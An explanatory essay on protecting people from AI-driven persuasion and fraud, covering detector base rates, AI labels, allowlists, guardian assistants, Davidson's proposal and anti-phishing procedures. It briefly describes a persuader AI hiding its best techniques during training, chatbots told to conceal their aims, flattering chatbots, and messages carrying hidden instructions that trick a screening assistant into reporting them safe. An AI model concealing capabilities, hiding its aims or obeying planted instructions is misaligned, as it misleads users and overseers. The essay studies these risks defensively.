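|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it is called the *base-rate fallacy*. In the example, catching every manipulative message instead of 99% would barely help, because nearly all the errors are honest messages wrongly flagged. For nine out of ten alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest message in 9,000.

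*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that searches a computer's activity records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million records a day, including ten from each of two attempted break-ins, so only one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack. Even software that flagged all of these could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

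Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false alarm rates had fallen at most tenfold since then, while network traffic had grown by more than that. Erbacher calculated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift to examine the false alarms from a single typical tool. This exaggerates the work because it treats every packet of data as a separate case, but even a hundredth of that number would be too many for most organisations.

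Spam filters have succeeded partly because spam is common. When 45% of email is spam, about 99% of the alarms from the detector in the example are correct. Nobody knows what share of messages is manipulative, and the answer depends heavily on the definition. The share would be fairly high if the definition included most advertising, and very low if it included only deliberate attempts to defraud the reader.

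The base rate also makes small tests of detectors hard to interpret. In their phishing study, for example, Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on too few legitimate emails to show whether it wrongly flags 0.1% of them or 15%. If one email in 100 is fraudulent, 91% of the emails it flags would be fraudulent at the 0.1% rate, but only 6% at the 15% rate.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 1,098 flagged messages, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 98 of the manipulative messages and about 10 of the honest ones. About 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if both detectors use similar AI models, they may wrongly flag the same honest messages, and the second check would add little.

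An allowlist doesn't avoid false alarms either. Suppose Ana receives 999 honest messages in a month, 50 of them from people she has never dealt with. The detector wrongly flags about ten, while an allowlist of known senders blocks all 50. Still, the allowlist doesn't have to recognise the attack, so a stranger can't get past it by writing a better message. A payroll server loses little from an allowlist of programs because it rarely needs a new one. Ana would lose much more, since new customers, job offers and unfamiliar ideas often come from strangers.

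### How well detectors and people do

Detection of AI-written text works better than its reputation suggests. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to say which of 300 articles were AI-written. People who often used language models for writing were very good at this, and a majority vote of five of them got only one article wrong. People who seldom used them did little better than guessing. The same year, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detection software made almost no mistakes on longer passages, though an open-source detector made many.

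Fake voices and videos are harder to spot. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that people recognised cloned voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. These results may already be out of date, as both fakes and detectors keep changing.

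Even a perfect test for AI authorship would be a weak test for manipulation, because honest people use AI too. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI writes about half of all spam. If it also writes 30% of honest email (an invented figure), learning that a message is AI-written raises the odds that it is spam by a factor of only 1.7.

Detecting manipulation directly is much harder. Yuxin Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 fictional dialogues that people had labelled for manipulation. They found that leading language models were poor at identifying manipulation and naming the technique. The model that Kowal and colleagues used to judge replies usually agreed with people, but it only had to decide whether a reply was trying to persuade. That doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, such as a doctor urging a patient to take a medicine.

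### Telling people what they are reading

A detector that often makes mistakes could still label messages instead of blocking them. Some laws already require a label for AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one crediting it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100. The effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with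 a margin of about 1.8 points either way.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion rather than ratings, and people may rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it.

A label may work better if it also reveals the sender's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a persuasive chatbot, which behaved the same way for everyone. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position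 it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, moved only 6.3 points.

People probably learned nothing new from the AI label, since at least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They were judging the same chatbot but knew more about its purpose, which a detector usually can't identify from the words alone.

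Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, and they warn that the benefit may fade as people get used to such notices. The benefit also depends on the notice being truthful. A lawful campaign might comply, although people who read the instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. A fraudster would lie, so disclosure is more useful for regulating legitimate companies than for stopping criminals.

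Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. The banner had no detectable effect on whether they thought they were in the right or planned to make amends, though the data don't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who saw warnings still felt just as understood and cared for. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot that tries to change their minds than with one that agrees with them.

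### Approved sources for people

People already use allowlists for information. A closed messaging group accepts posts only from members its administrator has admitted. This keeps strangers out, but a member who believes a false rumour can still forward it to people who trust that member. A curated feed, which shows only accounts that its user or an editor has picked, has the same weakness.

Wikipedia applies its rules to sources instead of authors. Almost anyone can edit it, but claims that other editors are likely to challenge need a reliable published source. Editors of the English version keep a public list of what they have concluded about frequently disputed sources, and in 2017 they decided that articles should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*. The list approves some sources and blocks others, and editors can argue for changes to it in public. Like a program allowlist, it takes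 a great deal of work to maintain, and volunteers do that work.

Pictures and videos can carry evidence of their origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, together with a hash of the contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone who opens the file can check whether the record still matches the contents and whether a trusted organisation vouches for the signer.

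The record shows where a file came from, but not whether it is true. If someone posts a genuine photograph of a flood with the name of the wrong city, the photograph's record is still valid. Signatures can also be misused. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. A missing record doesn't suggest that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have none and social networks often remove the records. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms in 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

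### Errors in the list, and control over it

An attacker who can't get onto a list of approved sources can deceive or take over a source that is already on it. The Emulex hoax worked because news services trusted the distributor of the false press release. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama, and American share prices briefly plunged. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of the same problem in software, where attackers may steal a trusted signing certificate or break into a legitimate website that their targets visit. An approved source is a more valuable target than an ordinary one because its readers have less reason to check what it publishes.

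A strict list of approved sources also makes its own errors harder to find. Suppose someone reads only ten approved newspapers, and all ten repeat a false report from the same agency. If the correction appears only on an unapproved website, everything this person reads about the subject will confirm the error. Christiano's suggestion of restricting people's contact with others to controlled settings would carry this risk for nearly all of their beliefs. The guide by Sedgewick and colleagues describes a partial remedy for software, an "audit mode" that lets unapproved programs run but records them. A reading filter could mark unapproved sources without hiding them, or save what it blocked for the reader to check later. Either approach would let readers find the correction, but could also expose them to manipulation from unapproved sources.

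Whoever keeps a list of approved sources gains power over everyone who relies on it. In October 2021 the Chinese government published a list of 1,358 outlets whose news other websites could republish. It left out *Caixin*, a business magazine known for its investigative reporting, which had been on the previous list. Private groups can abuse this kind of power too. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and used it to promote nationalist versions of history, according to a 2021 report that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned.

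Letting people choose their own lists would limit this power. The social network Bluesky, for example, lets users pick among feeds and moderation services that other people run. But the quality of a list then depends on the judgement of the person who chooses it. Ana would probably have approved the friendly supplier within a few weeks, and someone who believes a conspiracy theory might approve only the people who spread it.

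When lists of approved sources compete, people can switch from one they distrust to another. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised pupils to use the English Wikipedia instead of the Croatian one. However, competing lists can share the same error. Browser makers each keep a list of companies they trust to confirm the identity of websites, and in 2011 all the main lists included DigiNotar, a Dutch company. An intruder there issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar soon after the discovery, but having several lists hadn't prevented the attack.

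The most practical reply is to require approved sources only where a mistake would do serious harm and good sources are easy to identify. Ana's company could accept new bank details only from suppliers it had checked, while leaving her free to talk to anyone. Voters could rely on the election authority alone for the date and place of voting and still read whatever they liked about the candidates. These lists can be short, and people lose little by ignoring other sources on such narrow questions. No comparable authority exists on whether to raise taxes or admit more immigrants, and a list that left out one side's sources would itself be a way of influencing the answer.

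## An AI assistant that screens what a person sees

Lists of approved sources can cover bank details and polling places, but most of what Ana reads and hears would still reach her unchecked. A *guardian assistant* is an AI system that screens or comments on what reaches a person, on that person's behalf. Developers can't patch Ana, but they could patch the assistant, as email providers do with spam filters. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early essay on the subject, lists such filters among possible remedies. The assistant could follow a conversation for months and notice when the friendly supplier moves from small talk to bank details.

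### Five designs

Suppose the supplier writes that his bank is closing his account, so he needs today's payment sent to a new one. An assistant could respond in five ways, from the least powerful to the most:

1. It comments. Ana sees the message with a note that this supplier has never changed his bank details before.
2. It warns. A notice interrupts Ana before she replies or pays.
3. It rewrites. Ana reads only that the supplier wants to use a new account, without the urgency or the friendly tone.
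4. It blocks. Ana never sees the message.
5. It acts in her place. It questions the supplier itself and tells Ana the result.

The more powerful designs can prevent more harm, but they make the assistant's mistakes harder to notice. Ana can compare a comment with the message beside it, but she may never find out if the assistant blocks an honest supplier.

Developers have already built versions of the most powerful design. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a telephone assistant that Pandit and colleagues built and which answers calls from unknown numbers and talks to the callers to find out whether they are human. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents a single model that detects a scam and then keeps the scammer talking.

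### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security has a standard for programs that stand guard over others. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user who had legitimate access. The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

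- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" here means only that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

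Anderson described a real system that failed the test. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The whole operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

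A guardian assistant fails the first requirement because much of what Ana hears never passes through a device. It can read her email, but it misses what a colleague tells her over lunch. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) mentions wearable prototypes that check spoken claims, but a device that listened all day would also record everyone Ana met. By Anderson's rule, anyone who can reach Ana without going through the assistant is part of her trusted base. If the supplier wins over her colleague and the colleague vouches for him at lunch, even a perfect email filter won't help.

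The assistant also fails the second requirement, because it has to read hostile text to judge it, and a language model receives its instructions and that text through the same channel. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a message to report it as safe, like the ones Microsoft's mail filter now quarantines. The assistant thus shares Ana's problem, which is that she learns and gets manipulated through the same channel. An attacker can also target Ana instead of the assistant. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scammer posing as a prosecutor who responds to an alert by producing forged court documents.

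The third requirement is the furthest from being met. The AI Watchdog prototype uses a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out from them how it will judge every possible message. Testers can try many examples, but Anderson considered this method weak even for ordinary software, arguing that if a team of attackers finds no flaw, the system's security is still unknown.

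A more basic difference is that a reference monitor only looks up permissions that someone has written down, whereas a guardian assistant has to use judgment, because nobody can write a table of which arguments may change Ana's mind. The assistant is therefore better suited to being an adviser outside the trusted base, with other safeguards to catch its mistakes. If Ana stops thinking about the messages it passes, it becomes part of the trusted base, because her safety then depends on it completely.

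### Davidson's proposal

An assistant that knows only familiar tricks will miss new ones. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), suggested finding the new ones first, much as software companies search their own products for flaws:

1. In a secure environment, researchers train a persuader AI to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works.
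2. An analyser AI studies these conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Researchers train simpler detector AIs to recognise each technique.
4. People check random samples of the analyser's and detectors' work.
5. Researchers train the persuader again, now against people who have a detector's help, and repeat the process until it finds no new techniques.

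Only the detectors are released from the laboratory. They would already have been exposed to the techniques that other AIs of the same generation could invent, so they should be able to detect those techniques before other AIs start using them.

A detector could report odds instead of a verdict, for example that AIs use a certain kind of argument three times as often for false conclusions as for true ones. If Ana thought a claim was equally likely to be true or false, learning that an AI had used this kind of argument for it would raise the probability that it is false from 50% to 75%. If only one such claim in 100 is false, the probability would rise from 1% to about 3%.

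The human checks work well only against frequent manipulation. If an AI manipulates people in 1% of its answers, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one manipulative answer. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. Davidson acknowledges that tricking people on 1,000 tasks out of a million, a rate of 0.1%, might be enough to cause great harm.

Davidson lists other weaknesses. Some techniques may work only in one setting or be too subtle for people to understand. An AI can also manipulate by omission, for example by never mentioning anything good about a group, so no single message looks suspicious. A persuader with goals of its own might hide its best techniques during training. He guesses that the method might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they otherwise could, but not vastly superhuman ones.

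One commenter doubted that anyone could be trusted with the techniques the persuader discovered, since criminals and advertisers would want them. The commenter also suspected that evolution has already made people fairly resistant to tricks that other people could think of, so the powerful ones may require superhuman ability. Researchers would then have fewer techniques to find, but would need a more dangerous persuader to find them.

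Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked whether the method could work for philosophy, where researchers have no agreed list of true and false statements to train on. Another commenter replied that habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions might also work on uncheckable ones. Dai thought this might help but doubted it would capture everything that matters. His objection matters little for fraud, because the facts about a bank account eventually become known, but it is much more serious for moral and political beliefs, which a defender can't check in the same way.

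### A friend who has changed their mind

Dai had raised a similar difficulty with Christiano in an earlier online exchange. Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems examine most messages first and tell the reader what effect each is meant to have. Senders who caused harm would also face legal liability or lose a deposit. Dai asked what such a system would do about an attacker who tells an AI to befriend Christiano, talk to him normally for as long as it takes, and convert him to some ideology that he will then spread to his friends.

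Dai tried to design a filter for this case. It would predict what an uncompromised friend might say and flag anything unusual. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai came to a surprising moral view by honest thought, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag him for mentioning it and perhaps block him. People would learn to say what the filters predicted, so moral progress would depend on those predictions. If the early filters were bad, they might be impossible to correct, because anyone proposing a correction could look like an attacker.

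Christiano replied that a filter should judge a message's effect rather than try to work out whether the sender is compromised. An attacker chooses a message because it is likely to mislead the reader, and a defender with an equally good AI can predict this too. Suppose a message will raise Ana's opinion of a policy by 20 points whether or not the policy is any good. An AI that predicts this can ignore those 20 points when it estimates what she would think after careful reflection. If the AI has all the attacker's information, no message can move its estimate in a direction that the attacker can predict.

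This protects the decisions the AI makes for Ana, but her own opinion still rises by 20 points unless the AI also withholds the message or explains the error. Christiano admitted that nobody has defined ideal reflection, and that an attacker may know things the defender doesn't.

The hardest case is an attacker whose AI drafts several messages a friend might naturally send, then sends the one that pushes most strongly towards the desired conclusion. Suppose honest messages push Ana one way or the other at random, typically by about 1 point, and the attacker always sends the best of ten drafts. If the effects are normally distributed, each of the attacker's messages pushes her about 1.5 points on average towards that conclusion. About one honest message in 16 pushes her at least that far in the same direction, so no single message stands out. But nine of the attacker's messages push her about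 14 points in total, while nine honest messages would rarely push her more than 6.

Christiano thought that a filter would notice when someone's messages push the same way nine times in a row. But a friend who has just read a convincing book would do the same. Christiano granted that the filter can't distinguish the friend from an attacker by the messages alone, because it never sees the drafts that the attacker threw away. He thought this problem arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but the reader and the reader's AI don't. This seems quite common, since learning such things is one of the main reasons to talk to other people.

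Criminals already exploit a simpler form of this weakness. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of scams in which a fake romance leads to a fake investment. It also compares an AI with a human operator in seven-day text relationships. Existing safeguards failed to stop the AI because each kind, supportive message looked harmless on its own. An assistant that followed the whole week would have more evidence, but a real romance may look the same until someone asks for money.

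### Trials of protective assistants

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a warning assistant on 150 Americans. Each participant planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that made ten scripted attempts to steer them, for example by flattering them or praising an inferior hotel. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a second AI detected manipulation. The dog named the suspected trick and asked a question about it. The table shows how often people did what the chatbot wanted.

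| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect, and with groups this small the true benefit could be from about 8 to 28 points. In one choice, 50% of people without help picked a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning. Yet the warnings didn't make people better at recognising manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of people never flagged a single manipulative message.

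The dog may just have made people warier in general. In the most successful group, nearly a third of its alarms were for messages with no scripted manipulation. The main measure covers only choices in which the chatbot was steering people, so it can't show whether people also turned down good suggestions.

Kim and colleagues tested warnings during a simulated telephone scam. In South Korea, 98 people listened to a caller who claimed to be a prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. They knew he might be a fraud. One group got no warnings, one got a single warning when the caller asked about money, and one got, at every stage, a prediction of what a scammer would say next. At the last stage, average suspicion was 4.4 without warnings, 5.6 with one warning and 5.7 with predictions. The single warning did almost as well as the predictions, though the researchers credit the predictions.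 Participants had no money at stake, and the study measured their suspicion, not whether they would have hung up.

Even a general warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from giving people one before they talked to a persuasive AI.

An assistant could also offer to discuss a false belief afterwards. In the best-known of the trials on conspiracy theories, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about one they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

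Simple fact-checking has a weaker record. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. The verdicts were right about most false headlines but did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

### Relying on the assistant too much

People may trust an assistant more than it deserves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. These figures don't prove that people relied on the chatbot too much, since following good advice is sensible, but they suggest how many might follow bad advice.

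*Risks from AI persuasion* explains how such trust could grow. An assistant gives correct answers about trains, recipes and tax forms, which its user can check. The user then starts to trust answers they can't check, lets the assistant summarise the news, and eventually finds it hard to switch to another product.

Five studies with 731 people, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. An assistant would therefore help Ana more by telling her that the account number differs from the one on last month's invoice, which she can check in seconds, than by telling her that the supplier's tone is manipulative.

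### Whose interests the assistant serves

Even an assistant with no interests of its own has to decide when to obey its user. Suppose Ana tells hers to stop warning her about the supplier. In comments on the strategy-stealing assumption, Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes allows hostile AIs to exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the AI should follow the preferences its user would have on reflection, including the wish to stay in control. But an assistant that overrules Ana based on what it predicts she would want is hard to distinguish from one that has taken control from her.

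The assistant's maker may also have other interests. If it sells advertising, it has a reason to warn users about other companies' manipulation and overlook its sponsors'. In the shopping trial described earlier, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, some participants received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw "Sponsored" labels beside those products. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, such labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, and fewer than one person in four noticed the steering.

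Political bias could be even harder to notice. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that arguments slipped into ordinary chats change few minds, but a guardian assistant can also control what its user sees. Suppose it flags 12% of one party's messages as manipulative and 8% of the other's. No single user would notice, and an auditor would need about 900 messages from each party to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might not be bias, because one party's messages might be more manipulative. A better test is to submit the same message twice and change only the party's name.

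Letting everyone choose their own assistant avoids giving one company this power. But *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that people might then choose assistants that share their ideology, because they fear other assistants would manipulate them. They could end up in groups that can no longer reason with each other.

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would reduce the trust required. Independent researchers could test the exact model that people use, and users could run it on their own devices without sending private conversations to a company. AI Watchdog used a model with published weights for this reason, although in the trial it ran on the researchers' server. But attackers can also download the model and privately rewrite a message until it passes.

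Ana could also use several assistants from makers with different interests. If one hides an article and the others show it, she can ask why. This works less well if the assistants share blind spots.

Audits can find bias but can't prove its absence. Anderson worried about *trap doors*, hidden functions that someone could put into a system and activate later, and he saw no way to rule them out while the manufacturer maintained the software. A guardian assistant has the same problem, because an audit covers only the version tested, and the maker may replace it the next night. Auditing every update before release would ensure that users run only audited versions, but it would leave them unprotected against new tricks during each audit.

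## Procedures that stop a whole type of deception

Filters, labels and guardian assistants work only if someone or something recognises the deception. Software engineers can sometimes avoid having to find and patch flaws one at a time by redesigning a program so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. The equivalent for people is a procedure that limits what a deceived person can do, so that the attack fails even if its target believes the lie.

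### Two classes of software flaw

Many serious software flaws are mistakes in handling memory. A program written in an older language such as C or C++ can write data past the end of the space reserved for it, and an attacker can use this overflow to take control. Rust, a newer language, is *memory-safe*. Its compiler rejects most programs that could make this mistake, and a running program stops instead of writing outside the reserved space.

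Google now writes much of Android's new code in Rust. Memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is little to base a rate on, but even the highest rate compatible with finding only one, roughly 1.1 per million, would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison is biased towards Rust, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Rust also does not prevent other kinds of mistake, such as the Unicode flaw in Microsoft's web server, which came from checking a request before translating it and could occur in any language.

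*SQL injection* is a flaw in how websites send commands to databases. Suppose a site looks up customers by pasting whatever the visitor types into the command `find the customer whose name is "…"`. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by "or 1 = 1". Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. Developers can try to remove suspicious characters, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call such techniques brittle and often easy to bypass, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The agencies recommend *parameterised queries*, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats everything the visitor typed as a name to search for, and finds no match.

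A remedy like this works only where developers use it. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, software makers were still shipping products with this flaw after two decades of warnings. In 2023 criminals used a flaw of this kind in the file-transfer program MOVEit to attack thousands of organisations.

Ana's company can separate commands from data in the systems she uses, even though nobody can do this in her mind, because warnings and lies both reach her as words.

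### Logins that a deceived person can't give away

The best example is the *passkey*, which replaces a password with a secret stored on a phone, a computer or a small physical security key. It works like this:

1. When Ana registers with a site, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. It keeps the secret key and sends the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number.
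3. Ana's browser passes the number to the device, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device signs the number with the key for that address, and the site checks the signature.

A perfect copy of the login page for Ana's bank still has a different address, so the device has no key for it. Even if the copy completely convinces her, she can't type the bank's key or read it out over the phone, because she doesn't know it. A one-time code sent by text message doesn't protect her this way, because she can type it into the fake page and the attacker can use it seconds later.

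Attackers tried this on the internet company Cloudflare in July 2022. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes how at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have noticed. Three employees entered their passwords. That is at most 4% of the recipients, which would be a good result in a phishing test, but one password could have been enough to get in. The attackers tried to log in with these passwords and failed because every employee also needed a security key. A very similar attack around the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company.

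In a larger study with similar results, Google (2019) and two universities spent a year studying attempts to take over accounts. The study covered over 350,000 attempts on a sample of 1.2 million users, according to Security Boulevard (2019). Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%, respectively. Google found no successful targeted phishing of anyone who logged in only with a security key. Those users were probably few and unusually careful, so this result is a weaker reason to trust the keys than the way they work.

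In a 2026 survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, 57% of organisations still relied on methods open to phishing for employees' everyday logins.

### Help desks and account recovery

People lose their phones, so every login system needs a way to restore access, and this often depends on someone's judgement. *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks*, from the login software vendor Okta, describes attackers who phone a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a password reset. If they succeed, they register their own device on the account and try to reach the payroll system. According to the security vendor Abnormal AI, IBM's 2026 breach report ranks this kind of impersonation as the third most common way into an organisation and the second most costly.

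In a more recent scheme, the attackers phone the employee instead. Okta has tracked a group, active since at least June 2026, that targets organisations whose staff can reset their own passwords. During the call, the attacker starts the "forgot password" process and talks the employee into approving it. Okta has not seen this group use a fake login page.

These attacks bypass the passkey by exploiting account recovery. To prevent them, recovery has to be as secure as login. For example, a help desk could reset an account only after calling the employee at the number in the personnel file, however convincing the original caller sounds. This makes recovery slower for everyone who has really lost a phone.

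### Five procedures for people

In a **call-back**, the recipient of an unusual request contacts the supposed sender before acting, using a number obtained earlier from another source. This stops impersonation, including cloned voices and messages from a hijacked email account, because the real person can deny the request. It doesn't stop a dishonest person who uses their own name. It would also have failed Ana if the number in her files had come from the false supplier, so the company should get the number from an independent source.

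Call-back also helps when a bank calls to report a real theft but its customers have learned to hang up on such calls. The major retail banks in Singapore now send a notice through their apps when they start a call, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Customers can check the app instead of judging the caller's voice.

**Requiring approval by two people** stops an attack that deceives, bribes or threatens only one employee. It helps more when the second person checks independently. If a fraudster has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them separately, both approve the payment 1% of the time. If the second person trusts the first and approves 80% of what arrives, the payment goes through 8% of the time, only slightly less than the 10% with a single approver.

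**Waiting periods.** A delay before a payment leaves or a contract takes effect stops attacks that depend on haste, and gives other people time to object. It works badly against a patient attacker. The persuasion may not wear off overnight either, since a good part of AI's effect on political opinions was still there after a month. A short delay is useful mainly if someone uses it to check the payment or contract.

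A spending limit reduces the loss from a deception without stopping the deception. Singapore's banks offer a "Money Lock", which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. A limit on each payment still lets a fraudster ask for many small ones, so a limit on the total sent to new recipients is safer.

**The secret ballot.** Suppose someone offers Ana $50 for her vote. If she marks her ballot alone and can't take away proof, she can accept the money and vote as she likes. The buyer knows this and so has little reason to pay. For the same reason, an employer has little reason to threaten to dismiss her over her vote. Unlike most protections, this one works even if she wants to sell her vote, because she can't prove how she voted.

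There is good historical evidence that secrecy changes votes. Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) found that before the reform, right-wing parties did much better where landlords had more control over their workers, and that this difference disappeared afterwards. But Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) found that parties in rural New York responded to the secret ballot by paying opponents' supporters to stay at home, since a buyer can see who turns up. Postal votes and photographs of marked ballots also give buyers some proof of how people voted. And a secret ballot doesn't protect Ana from someone who persuades her to want a different result.

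### The Arup fraud, step by step

The 2024 fraud against Arup shows where the payment procedures would have applied. In mid-January, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). He then joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

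The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, explains that the criminals had made the video beforehand from public recordings. Nobody in the meeting interacted with the employee. The fake officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

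| Step | What could have stopped it | How that could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Message about a secret transaction | Ringing the financial officer on the number in the company directory | The employee obeys the request for secrecy |
| Video meeting | The same call, made after the meeting | The faces seem proof enough |
| First transfer | Approval by a second person | The second person was deceived by the same meeting |
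| First transfer | A waiting period for new accounts | Nobody uses the time to check |
| The other 14 transfers | A weekly limit on payments to new accounts | Someone raises the limit on the false officer's orders |

Call-back comes earliest and would probably have been enough, since the employee eventually made the same check with head office, but too late. A second approval might not have stopped the fraud. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that other employees were also told to attend the meeting, so the natural second approver might have seen the same fake faces. A weekly limit of $1 million would have let the fraud succeed but reduced the loss by 96%. A seven-day hold might have saved nearly all the money, if the employee had still checked with head office when he did.

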